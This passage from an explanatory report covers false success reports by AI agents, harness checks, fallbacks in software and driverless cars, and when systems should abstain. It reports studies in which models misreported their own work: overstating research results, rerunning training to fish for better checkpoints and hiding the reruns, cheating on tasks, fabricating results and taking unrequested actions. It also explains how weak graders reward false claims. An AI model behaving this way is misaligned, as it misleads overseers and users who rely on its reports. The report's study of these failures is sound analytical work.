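| Evidence and enforcement (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

Under SilentGuard, no open model was wrong in more than 4% of faulty runs, whereas evidence and permission together had worked well for only some of them. The average error rate of the three GPT-5.6 models fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. Removing the failed count matters for this result. When a version left the count visible but refused to accept it, the open models were wrong in 8.8% of runs, often because they kept changing the query until another count passed.

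The experiment also shows that a judge needs evidence beyond the response it is checking, and that the harness must act on its verdict. When a language model judged only the catalogue's response, about 71% of answers were wrong, even when the harness blocked whatever the model called suspect. When the model also saw the results of the extra queries, blocking cut wrong answers to 6.1%, but 71.2% were still wrong when the harness only passed on the model's advice. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer model from IBM that grades each tool result as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished. It nearly doubled one measure of success on database questions. Such a reviewer can recognise the text "Service under maintenance" in a response marked as a success, but a plausible wrong count contains no similar sign of failure.

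Enforcement leaves more questions unanswered, including some the system would have answered correctly. On the faulty catalogue, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If 2,500 of 10,000 questions met a fault like those in the test, SilentGuard would prevent about 1,800 wrong answers and lose 350 correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile unless losing a correct answer does more than five times as much harm as giving a wrong one. The tradeoff was worse on six kinds of fault that the researchers invented after finishing the design. When they ran the harness without a model, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5% and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%, so it prevented fewer than two wrong answers for each correct one lost.

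Catching the mistake before the call takes less work. In a test on nine of the real services, agents received documentation with one misnamed filter, and the open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. A harness that compared each filter name with the service's published list and returned an error for unknown names cut this to 21.0%. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8% because the agents could fix the name and repeat the call.

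A harness can report false success too. One version calculated a replacement for each failed count using another method and labelled the replacement verified. It worked well on the faults it was designed for, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. But on 216 tasks with the newly invented faults, it released 49 wrong counts labelled verified.

### Overstated research results

Recent models also overstate their research results, which are harder to check than counts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's gain, or 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models implied in their write-ups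 that they had succeeded.

When they made little progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. If chance typically moves such scores by about 1 point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average look 1.5 points better than the method really is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its own out.

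Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye point out that this was not directly untrue, so a record can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. If the harness had listed all training runs, the list would have exposed the reruns but not the borrowed ideas. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method and didn't mention that it had done so.

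Developers have described similar behaviour. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission of "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. According to an assessment of the later Mythos 5.2, quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work in biology exercises.

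According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's tests found dishonest summaries of programming work in 4.6% of cases for its June 2026 models, down from 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that reports honestly on its code could still overstate a research result, where no failing test would contradict the claim.

### Does scoring only completion reward false claims?

A common explanation for false reports of success is that training rewards only completed tasks. How well this explains them depends on how the grader decides that a task is complete. If the grader is a language model that reads the transcript and catches 60% of false claims, a false claim earns 0.4 points on average and an honest report of failure earns 0, so training favours the false claim. Advani's results suggest that such a grader would also teach the model to sound confident.

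A grader that checks the database, or a code grader that compares the output with the correct values, gives a failed task 0 whether the model reports failure or claims success. So a model that is unsure whether its work succeeded loses nothing by claiming that it did, much as some scoring rules reward guessing.

The explanation fits the evidence, but none of these studies trained the same model under two scoring rules and compared its reports. The agent's design and its instructions clearly contribute too. In AppWorld, the same model families wrote "fail" under some agent designs and never under others. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows to be false when operators instruct it to. A company that tells its agent to end every conversation with good news may get false reports regardless of how the developer trained the model.

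### Who should write each field

The author of a record matters as much as its fields. For the six fields of a documented outcome, the evidence supports this division:

| Field | Who should supply it |
|---|---|
| Input | The harness, from the file or request it passed on |
| What the system attempted | The harness, from its list of every call, including repeats |
| What resulted | A check of the output or of the world, with the model's claim stored separately |
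| What changed in the world | The database, bank or other system that holds the change |
| Cause, if known | The harness for error codes. The model may add an explanation, labelled as its own |
| Whether a retry is safe | A rule that a programmer wrote for each tool |

Changes a model makes in the world need to be checked against an outside source, partly because the model may do more than the user asked, and a summary of the requested work could easily omit the extra actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 models take unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

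AppWorld's status field was stored in a database, but the agent wrote it, so it was still a claim rather than evidence. For a payment, the harness should look up the transaction in the bank's records, using a login that lets the agent read the account history but not change it. If no check is possible, the result field should contain "not checked". The agent's claims are still worth keeping, because comparing them with later results shows how often they are true.

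The model can safely write the parts that need judgement and that nobody will mistake for measurements. For example, it might suggest that a fold covers the total or recommend asking the supplier for a flat scan, and a clerk can look at the photograph and disagree.

### What these checks miss

The count check can fail even on simple questions. If the service treats part-paid invoices as unpaid, it might return 75 unpaid and 325 others, which add up to 400, so the wrong count passes. The check can also reject a correct count. If 10 of the 400 invoices have no payment status, the service may return 60 and 330, which add up to only 390. Dip and colleagues also built a service that gave false but consistent answers to every query, and the check caught at most 2.8% of them. Only a second, independent source could have caught the rest.

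The agent may also send the wrong query. The researchers replayed 60 wrong answers that SilentGuard had let through on real services. The count check would have caught 8. In 14 others the agent had dropped one of the two conditions, and in 38 it had written a different query, such as one that searched for plain words instead of a named field. The service had answered those queries consistently, so the check would have missed them.

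A check of the final state can miss errors in how the agent reached it. For example, the database may show a refund for the right amount even though the agent never verified the customer's identity. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes.

Agents can also pass an automatic test without doing the work. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, though METR considered neither figure robust. The whole difference came from runs in which the model cheated, which a simple pass/fail check would have recorded as completed.

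Some claims cannot be checked by querying a system's state. No database records whether a training method is new, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result themselves.

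## Fallbacks and how they fail

When a check rejects an output, the system can return a record that it has no answer, or it can use a fallback, which is a second method for producing the output when the first fails. The cruder reader that returned 1,500 euros for the folded invoice was a fallback. Fallbacks can raise coverage, but the second method is usually weaker and less tested than the first, and it may fail for the same reason.

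### Retries, spare copies and safe states

People often call any response to a failed step a fallback, but some of these responses solve different problems:

| Response | What the system does | Invoice example | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeats the same method | Sends the page to the same reader again | Brief faults, such as a lost connection |
| Redundancy | Uses a spare copy of the same method | Sends the page to another server running the same reader | Broken machines |
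| Fallback | Uses a different method | Picks the largest number on the page | Weaknesses of the main method |
| Safe state | Stops where waiting does little harm | Leaves the invoice unpaid and alerts a clerk | Failures that no method can fix in time |

Retries and spare copies don't help when the input itself causes the failure. The backup for the British air traffic system ran the same software on the same flight plan, so it stopped too. Which state is safe depends on the surroundings as well as the system. For example, a stopped car can do much more harm at a junction than in a parking space.

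### The Simplex architecture

Some fallbacks are proven to work. The Simplex architecture combines a capable program that engineers cannot prove safe with a simple one that they can. Lui Sha described it in a paper on complexity and reliability (Sha, 2001) and explained it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008).

Suppose a system has to sort 10,000 invoices by date. Bubble sort is simple enough that engineers can prove it always sorts correctly, but it needs up to about 50 million comparisons. A more complicated method might need only about 130,000 but contain bugs. The system runs the complicated method first, with a time limit, and lets it rearrange the invoices but not change, add or delete any. It then checks that each invoice is dated no earlier than the one before, which takes 9,999 comparisons. If the check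 fails or the time runs out, the system runs bubble sort, so the result is always correct, whatever bugs the complicated method has.

A controller that steers a machine is harder to check, because nobody may be able to tell whether a single command is right. Simplex therefore checks where the command would lead:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the machine would be in afterwards.
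3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the machine carries out the command.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 43 metres away. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The complex controller issues a command to hold the speed for a tenth of a second. That would leave 41 metres, so the monitor allows it. Repeating the command would leave 39 metres, so the monitor rejects it and the car brakes, stopping a metre from the wall. If the monitor had waited until the complex controller was obviously failing, say at 30 metres, the car would have hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

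Engineers call the set of recoverable states the stability envelope. According to *Using simplicity to control complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 paper, designers build the simple controller from well-understood methods that make this envelope as large as possible, and accept lower performance in return. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, and its secondary controller used control rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

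According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex program cannot corrupt the simple one or the monitor, that the simple program runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed. Faults outside those assumptions can still defeat the design. On ice, the car in the example might brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared and need 80 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumed a dry road would switch to the simple program much too late.

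The method also needs a test that takes little work, and no such test exists for reading an invoice, because checking a total properly means reading the page again. A company could still apply the method to an agent's actions. The agent could edit draft payments freely, since a program can restore the earlier draft, but each transfer would have to pass a simple fixed check before the money left the account.

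### Sending the request to another model

Services built on language models often keep a second model in reserve. If the main model's server returns an error, the request times out, or the user has reached a usage limit, the harness sends the request to the second model, which may be smaller or come from a different company.

OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models, lets a developer list several models in order of preference. According to its documentation, it tries the next model if one is down, over its rate limit or blocked by content moderation. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so the developer's program can detect a switch, but the person using the program finds out only if the developer chooses to show it.

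When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it announced that a smaller version would take over once a user reached the usage limit. Users who read such an announcement know that a switch can happen, but they need a label on the answer to know when it has. During the launch, the software that chose between GPT-5's models broke for part of a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable, and promised to show more clearly which model was answering.

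An unlabelled switch to a reserve model also distorts test results. If the main model answers 90% of questions correctly and the reserve model 60%, a test in which the reserve model answered a tenth of the questions gives a score of 87%. That score is not the accuracy of either model, and it will change when an outage sends a different share of questions to the reserve model.

Switching models mid-task can do more damage when the model is acting as an agent. Suppose the main model orders a payment and then loses its connection. If the harness gives the fallback model only the user's original request, that model may order the payment again. The harness should therefore also pass on its own list of calls, including any whose outcome is unknown.

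### Amazon's case against fallback

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks, according to *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an essay by Jacob Gabrielson of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business. In a 2019 blog post of the same name, Gabrielson traces the argument against fallbacks to a 2006 internal document called "Modes Considered Harmful". The "modes" are the different ways a system behaves in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

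The essay's main example is an outage around 2001. Amazon's website had started showing shipping speeds for every product, and some pages listed 25 or more products. The database that held the speeds couldn't keep up, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a program that keeps copies of recent answers. If the cache failed, the web server would query the database directly.

This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and so did the web servers waiting for it, which took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped too, worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen product pages with no shipping speeds.

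The outage illustrates three of Gabrielson's objections. The fallback rarely ran, so its fault could go unnoticed for months. It was hard to test, because switching off one cache would have added very little load. And it added the most load to the database when the system was already failing. If caches normally answer 95% of queries, losing every cache multiplies the database's load by 20.

Even writing an error message can overload a machine if the error suddenly becomes frequent, as happened at Cloudflare. Gabrielson asks why a company would keep the main method if the fallback is more reliable. If the fallback is less reliable or slower, customers get the worse method just when something else has gone wrong.

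That last objection is weaker than the others, because a method can be too slow or inaccurate for everyday use and still be better than nothing. Gabrielson accepts this for airports, where staff write flight times on whiteboards when the display boards fail, even though whiteboards are hard to read and keep current. The essay also relies on one company's experience and doesn't count the fallbacks that worked. But its account of rarely used code agrees with the study by Yuan and colleagues, in which untested error handlers turned small faults into catastrophic failures.

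AWS recommends several alternatives to fallbacks. Engineers can spend the effort on making the main method more reliable, or send data to servers before they need it. Amazon's servers, for instance, receive login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the system that distributes new credentials breaks. A service can also return the error and let the program that called it decide what to do, which amounts to returning a documented outcome. The software steering a moving car can't do this, because no other program is ready to take over.

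### Running both methods all the time

If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends using it constantly. The system runs both methods on every request and sometimes returns the fallback's answer even when the main method worked, so engineers discover faults during normal operation. Gabrielson no longer calls this fallback, because the system has only one mode.

Using a fallback only lightly can hide its limits. If Amazon had sent 1% of its queries directly to the database, the database would have coped, which would have looked reassuring. Sending every query would have shown immediately that the database couldn't replace the caches. The engineers would then have had to buy a much larger database or give up the fallback.

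Choosing at random between two answers makes sense only if both are good enough. The invoice service shouldn't pay suppliers from its cruder reader's totals when the main reader has worked. It can still run the cruder reader on all 10,000 invoices, pay from the main reader's totals and compare the results. This takes extra processing but shows every day whether the cruder reader still runs and how often it is right. The comparison doesn't test what happens after the service switches to the cruder reader, so the company could also turn off the main reader for an hour on a quiet day and hold the payments until a clerk has looked at them.

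Another way to trust a fallback that seldom takes over is to prove in advance that it works, as in Simplex. This is realistic for bubble sort and some flight controllers, but nobody can currently do it for a language model that reads invoices.

### When both methods fail together

The chance that a main method A and a fallback B both fail on the same input is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

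Suppose a service reads invoices with system A and falls back to system B when A fails, and each system fails on 1% of invoices. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of 1%, or 1 invoice in 10,000. But if B fails on half of the invoices that A fails on, both fail on 1 in 200. A service with 10,000 invoices a day would then be left with 50 unread instead of one.

A fallback model can easily fail in half the cases where the first model fails, even if the two come from different companies. Suppose half of model A's failures come from outages at its company and half from unreadable pages. Model B runs on other servers, so it covers all of A's outages, but it can't read the unreadable pages either. B also has outages of its own, which bring its total failure rate to 1%. Separate tests would show that each model works 99% of the time, but not that the pair fails 50 times as often as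 two independent models would.

The company has to run both readers on the same invoices to find out how often both fail. In 10,000 invoices, A fails on about 100. If the failures were independent, B would fail on about one of those, but in this example it fails on about 50.

Engineers can remove some shared causes of failure. AWS groups its data centres into zones that are a meaningful distance apart and have separate power and network connections, and it avoids installing a software change in several zones at once. Shared weaknesses in software are harder to remove. In a 2001 paper, Sha questioned the common belief that building software in different ways makes a system robust, and treated the resources available for development as part of the problem.

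Adding a fallback may not help if building it takes time away from the main reader. Suppose a reader's failure rate doubles when its makers have half as much time. If they spend all their time on one reader, it fails on 1% of invoices. If they split their time equally between two readers, A and B, each fails on 2%. If those failures are independent, both readers fail on only 0.04% of invoices. But if B fails on half of the invoices that A fails on, both fail on 1%, which is no better than the single reader.

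### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had already programmed its driverless taxis to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where every driver must stop and take turns. In uncertain cases, the car sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for driverless passenger services, that the reply usually comes promptly.

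For the first few hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and replies slowed down, so some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It adds that Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

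The design relied on few cars needing help at the same time, which is reasonable when cars run into unusual situations separately. A power cut puts hundreds of cars in the same situation at once. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, for a total of 1,200 an hour. At 600 requests an hour, cars hardly wait. At 1,800 an hour, the backlog grows by 600 every hour, and a car that requests help after one hour waits 30 minutes.

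The design also treated waiting as a safe state, which is true for a few seconds at a quiet junction. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic but gave no figure for a normal day, so the number caused by dark signals is unknown.

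San Francisco's records show the harm more clearly. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked fire crews on their way to a burning building, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

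The same power cut also overloaded the telephone line that emergency workers can call when a Waymo car is in the way. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The city says the line had already failed to produce an effective response during an emergency in June 2025.

Other shared causes may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo blamed the number of requests and didn't mention lost connections. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some cars were blocking each other. Staff who handle each car separately may not realise that one has to move before another can.

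Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. This follows Amazon's advice to improve the main method, and it should help in the next power cut. But an earthquake could combine dark signals with blocked roads and broken networks, and marking the area wouldn't resolve everything the cars would need help with.

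In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. In May 2026, Waymo gave the regulator more information on how it protects riders during disruptions, according to CPUC (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that by August Waymo's cars were in 15 US cities and still met situations they had no script for.

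### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it moved off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

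The pull-over was a fallback. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software would either keep the car where it was or move it out of the traffic lane, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who was involved. The aim was to reduce danger and disruption. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition.

An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) published with its own investigation report, found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The choice went wrong in these steps:

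1. The car lost consistent track of the pedestrian about two seconds before it hit her. Just before the impact she was low and close to the car, where its laser sensors could detect only a raised leg.
2. The collision software used this poor tracking information and concluded that the impact was on the side of the car instead of the front.
3. For a side impact, it chose to pull over into the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop.
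4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software didn't accept the position and drove on.

The car stopped only because its wheels were turning at different speeds and another part of the software treated this as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

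The fallback relied on two assumptions: that the car had located the person correctly, and that leaving the lane was safer than staying in it. The location came from the same tracking that had just failed, so a wrong position before the impact made a bad choice afterwards much more likely. Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition is only a stable stop, and that reaching it can be dangerous. He thinks a car shouldn't move after a collision until it has established where everyone is, including anyone under it.

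Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them would have been justified, and suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because people had criticised earlier ones for blocking traffic. The Waymo stoppages show that this criticism had a basis. But collisions are much rarer than dark traffic lights in a power cut and seldom happen to many cars at once, so waiting for a person after a collision would rarely create a long queue. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

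### What a fallback has to record

Cruise's records covered the collision better than they covered the fallback, which was to pull over. Three minutes after the impact, the car sent the remote centre a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the pull-over. Cruise first classed the event as a minor collision and took two hours to raise it to a major one. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer worked out from technical data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. The full video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise found that its system notified staff only at 6:28 a.m., after processing the rest of the car's data. Remote staff had seen the car pulling over as it happened, but that information didn't reach the crisis team in time.

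A record of a fallback therefore has to continue until the fallback has finished, and include anything it changed in the world. For the folded invoice, it could have these entries:

| What to record | Entry for document 20 |
|---|---|
| Method that produced the output | Backup reader, with its version number |
| Why the main method failed | Total line not legible |
| Known weakness of the output | Largest number on the page, which may be a net amount |
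| What the fallback changed | Nothing |
| What the receiver may do with it | Use for cash forecasts, don't pay |

The entry should state the backup reader's known weakness, because "backup reader" means little to someone who doesn't know how that reader works. For a model fallback, the entry should give the exact name of the model that answered and, if an agent changed models during a task, the step at which it changed. As with estimated amounts, the label has to stay with the output.

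The service also has to count how often it uses the fallback. On a normal day, the main reader might supply 9,500 totals and the cruder fallback the other 500. If the main reader stops working, the fallback supplies all 10,000. Coverage is 100% in both cases, but the fallback's share rises from 5% to 100%, which an alarm can easily detect. Amazon similarly alerts its engineers when retries become frequent.

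The count should also include the invoices on which both the main reader and the fallback failed. Dividing the number of those invoices by the total number of times the main reader failed gives the chance that the fallback fails when the main reader has failed, so the company doesn't have to assume that the two readers fail independently.

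## Abstaining and handing over to a person

If the main reader and the fallback both fail on an invoice, the service can hand it over to a clerk. It can also do this earlier, when it has a total that may well be wrong. The service is then abstaining, which means explicitly declining to answer or act, or asking for clarification, because the output would be unreliable or harmful.

Several other responses resemble abstention. Suppose the reader can make out part of the folded total and gives its best guess, 1,800 euros, a 60% chance of being right. The payment program might get any of these messages:

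| Message | Kind of response |
|---|---|
| "Total uncertain, please check" | Abstention |
| "The text-recognition program crashed" | Error report |
| "This service doesn't process medical invoices" | Refusal on policy grounds |
| No message | Silent stop |

An error report describes a step that failed, whereas a system that abstains could often have given an answer. Abstention also differs from a policy refusal, which has nothing to do with uncertainty. A system that read documents more accurately would abstain less often, but if a policy barred it from processing medical invoices, it would refuse just as many of them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright as a separate subject. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count a silent stop as abstention, because it gives the user nothing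 to act on. It also doesn't count cases where an agent expresses doubts but carries out the action anyway.

### Chow's rule

Whether to answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on what the two kinds of mistake cost. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two early papers on this by C.-K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, about machines that recognise characters. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, a the cost of abstaining and e the cost of an error, and suppose a right answer costs nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e, so it is worthwhile if

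(1 − p) × e ≤ a, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − a/e.

If a clerk's check costs 2 euros and a wrong payment costs 10 euros to put right, the threshold is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Passing on a total with a 90% chance of being right costs 1 euro on average, which is less than the check. Passing on a total with a 70% chance costs 3 euros on average, so the service should hand it over to the clerk.

Costs can differ between invoices, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with an abstention cost that depends on the input. If a mistake on a large invoice would cost 1,000 euros, the threshold rises to 99.8%. If a mistake on a small invoice would cost less than the check, the service should always answer. For a yes-or-no question, the service should never abstain if abstaining costs more than half as much as an error, because one of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance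 of being correct.

### Trading coverage for fewer errors

Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of inputs a system answers, but it can also lower selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed this trade-off in 2010.

Suppose a reader attaches accurate confidence figures to 10,000 totals. It gives 7,000 of them a 99% chance of being right, 1,500 a 90% chance, 1,000 a 70% chance and 500 a 40% chance. With the same costs of 2 and 10 euros, the company can choose among these policies:

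| Totals the service passes on | Coverage | Wrong totals | Selective risk | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 820 | 8.2% | 8,200 |
| Those at 70% or above | 95% | 520 | 5.5% | 6,200 |
| Those at 90% or above | 85% | 220 | 2.6% | 5,200 |
| Those at 99% | 70% | 70 | 1.0% | 6,700 |

Chow's threshold of 80% gives the third row, which is the cheapest. The last row has the lowest risk, but the company pays 3,000 euros for extra checks to avoid 1,500 euros of errors. If the service records every abstention, the accounted share is 100% in all four rows.

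### Misplaced confidence on unfamiliar input

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that 90% of the answers with 90% confidence are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Small errors often do no harm because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability is on. With a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which large errors made the rule perform badly.

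Large errors are most likely on input unlike anything the system has learned from. Suppose 200 invoices arrive in a new layout, and the reader gives each total 95% confidence although half are wrong. The service passes them all on, and the 100 wrong payments cost 1,000 euros, while checking all 200 invoices would have cost 400. A general calibration test would hardly reveal the problem, because if the reader also gives 95% confidence to the other 9,800 totals and 95% of those are right, 94.1% of all the totals are right. The company could instead measure calibration separately for new suppliers, or send the first few invoices from each to a clerk regardless of confidence.

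In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form without the main name or object, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about "this chief". Coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%, because the models often asked what the question referred to, but selective risk rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. A calibrated system that followed Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would abstain more often as questions got harder, so at most about 20% of its answers would be wrong.

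About three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the gap or the assumption the model made to fill it. A program that searches answers for expressions of doubt would therefore miss most of the guesses.

### Why models guess

Tests of language models usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 73 on average if it guesses and 70 if it writes "I don't know" for the other 30. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, of which nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

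The paper proposes a penalty for errors, stated in the question itself. The instructions would name a confidence level t and award 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for an error. Answering then beats abstaining if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p − pt − t + pt > 0, which simplifies to p > t. A level of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 requires 9 points. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, but the paper prints 2.

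This is Chow's rule expressed in points. At a level of 0.8, the penalty for an error is 4 points. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" then loses 1 point and an error loses 5, the same ratio as 2 and 10 euros. In the example of 100 questions, guessing now scores 73 − 27 × 4 = −35, and abstaining still scores 70.

Kalai and colleagues want the level in the instructions because the model otherwise has no information about how cautious to be. They also want established benchmarks to adopt it, since developers could ignore a separate test for invented answers. They concede that the ideal penalty depends on the harm an error does, which varies between uses, and that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad. Even people who study abstention can score it wrongly. Sadi and colleagues' two raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team had to correct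 247 labels before its analysis.

Kirichenko and colleagues provide some evidence that training has the predicted effect. They tested Tülu 3 models saved at successive stages of training and found that the models abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This is closer to a direct test than the studies of false success, but the training data changed between stages as well as the reward.

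Penalising errors during training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when a model's attempts at a hard question are often all wrong except for one or two abstentions. If an error scores −1 and an abstention 0, training reinforces the abstentions before the model has found any right answers. Once every attempt is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model can learn nothing more from a method such as GRPO.

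*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such a collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. It also acknowledges that others have trained models successfully with three levels of reward. Its fix is closest to a method that rewards both right answers and accurate statements of confidence. Separating the two lets the harness apply the threshold, so a company can change it without retraining the model.

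### Questions without an answer

AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. Some lack a necessary fact, as when a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, are matters of opinion, have an unclear purpose, depend on recent events or have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also created unanswerable questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often each abstained when it should have.

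The results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not make it abstain more, and on one set it abstained less.

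The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models internally register that a problem can't be solved but fail to report it. A harness could search the reasoning for doubts, but when Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their grading, they also got more false alarms. A system prompt that described when to abstain worked better, with no significant loss of precision. The researchers still doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness.

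Some of the newest models abstain much more. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answer questions about four decades of satellite images and may always reply "insufficient evidence". For 41 of the questions, the agent had to recognise something with the help of a map, and the evidence was in fact sufficient. The last two columns below follow from the published rates:

| Model | Abstained | Right when it answered | Right overall | Wrong overall |
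|---|---|---|---|---|
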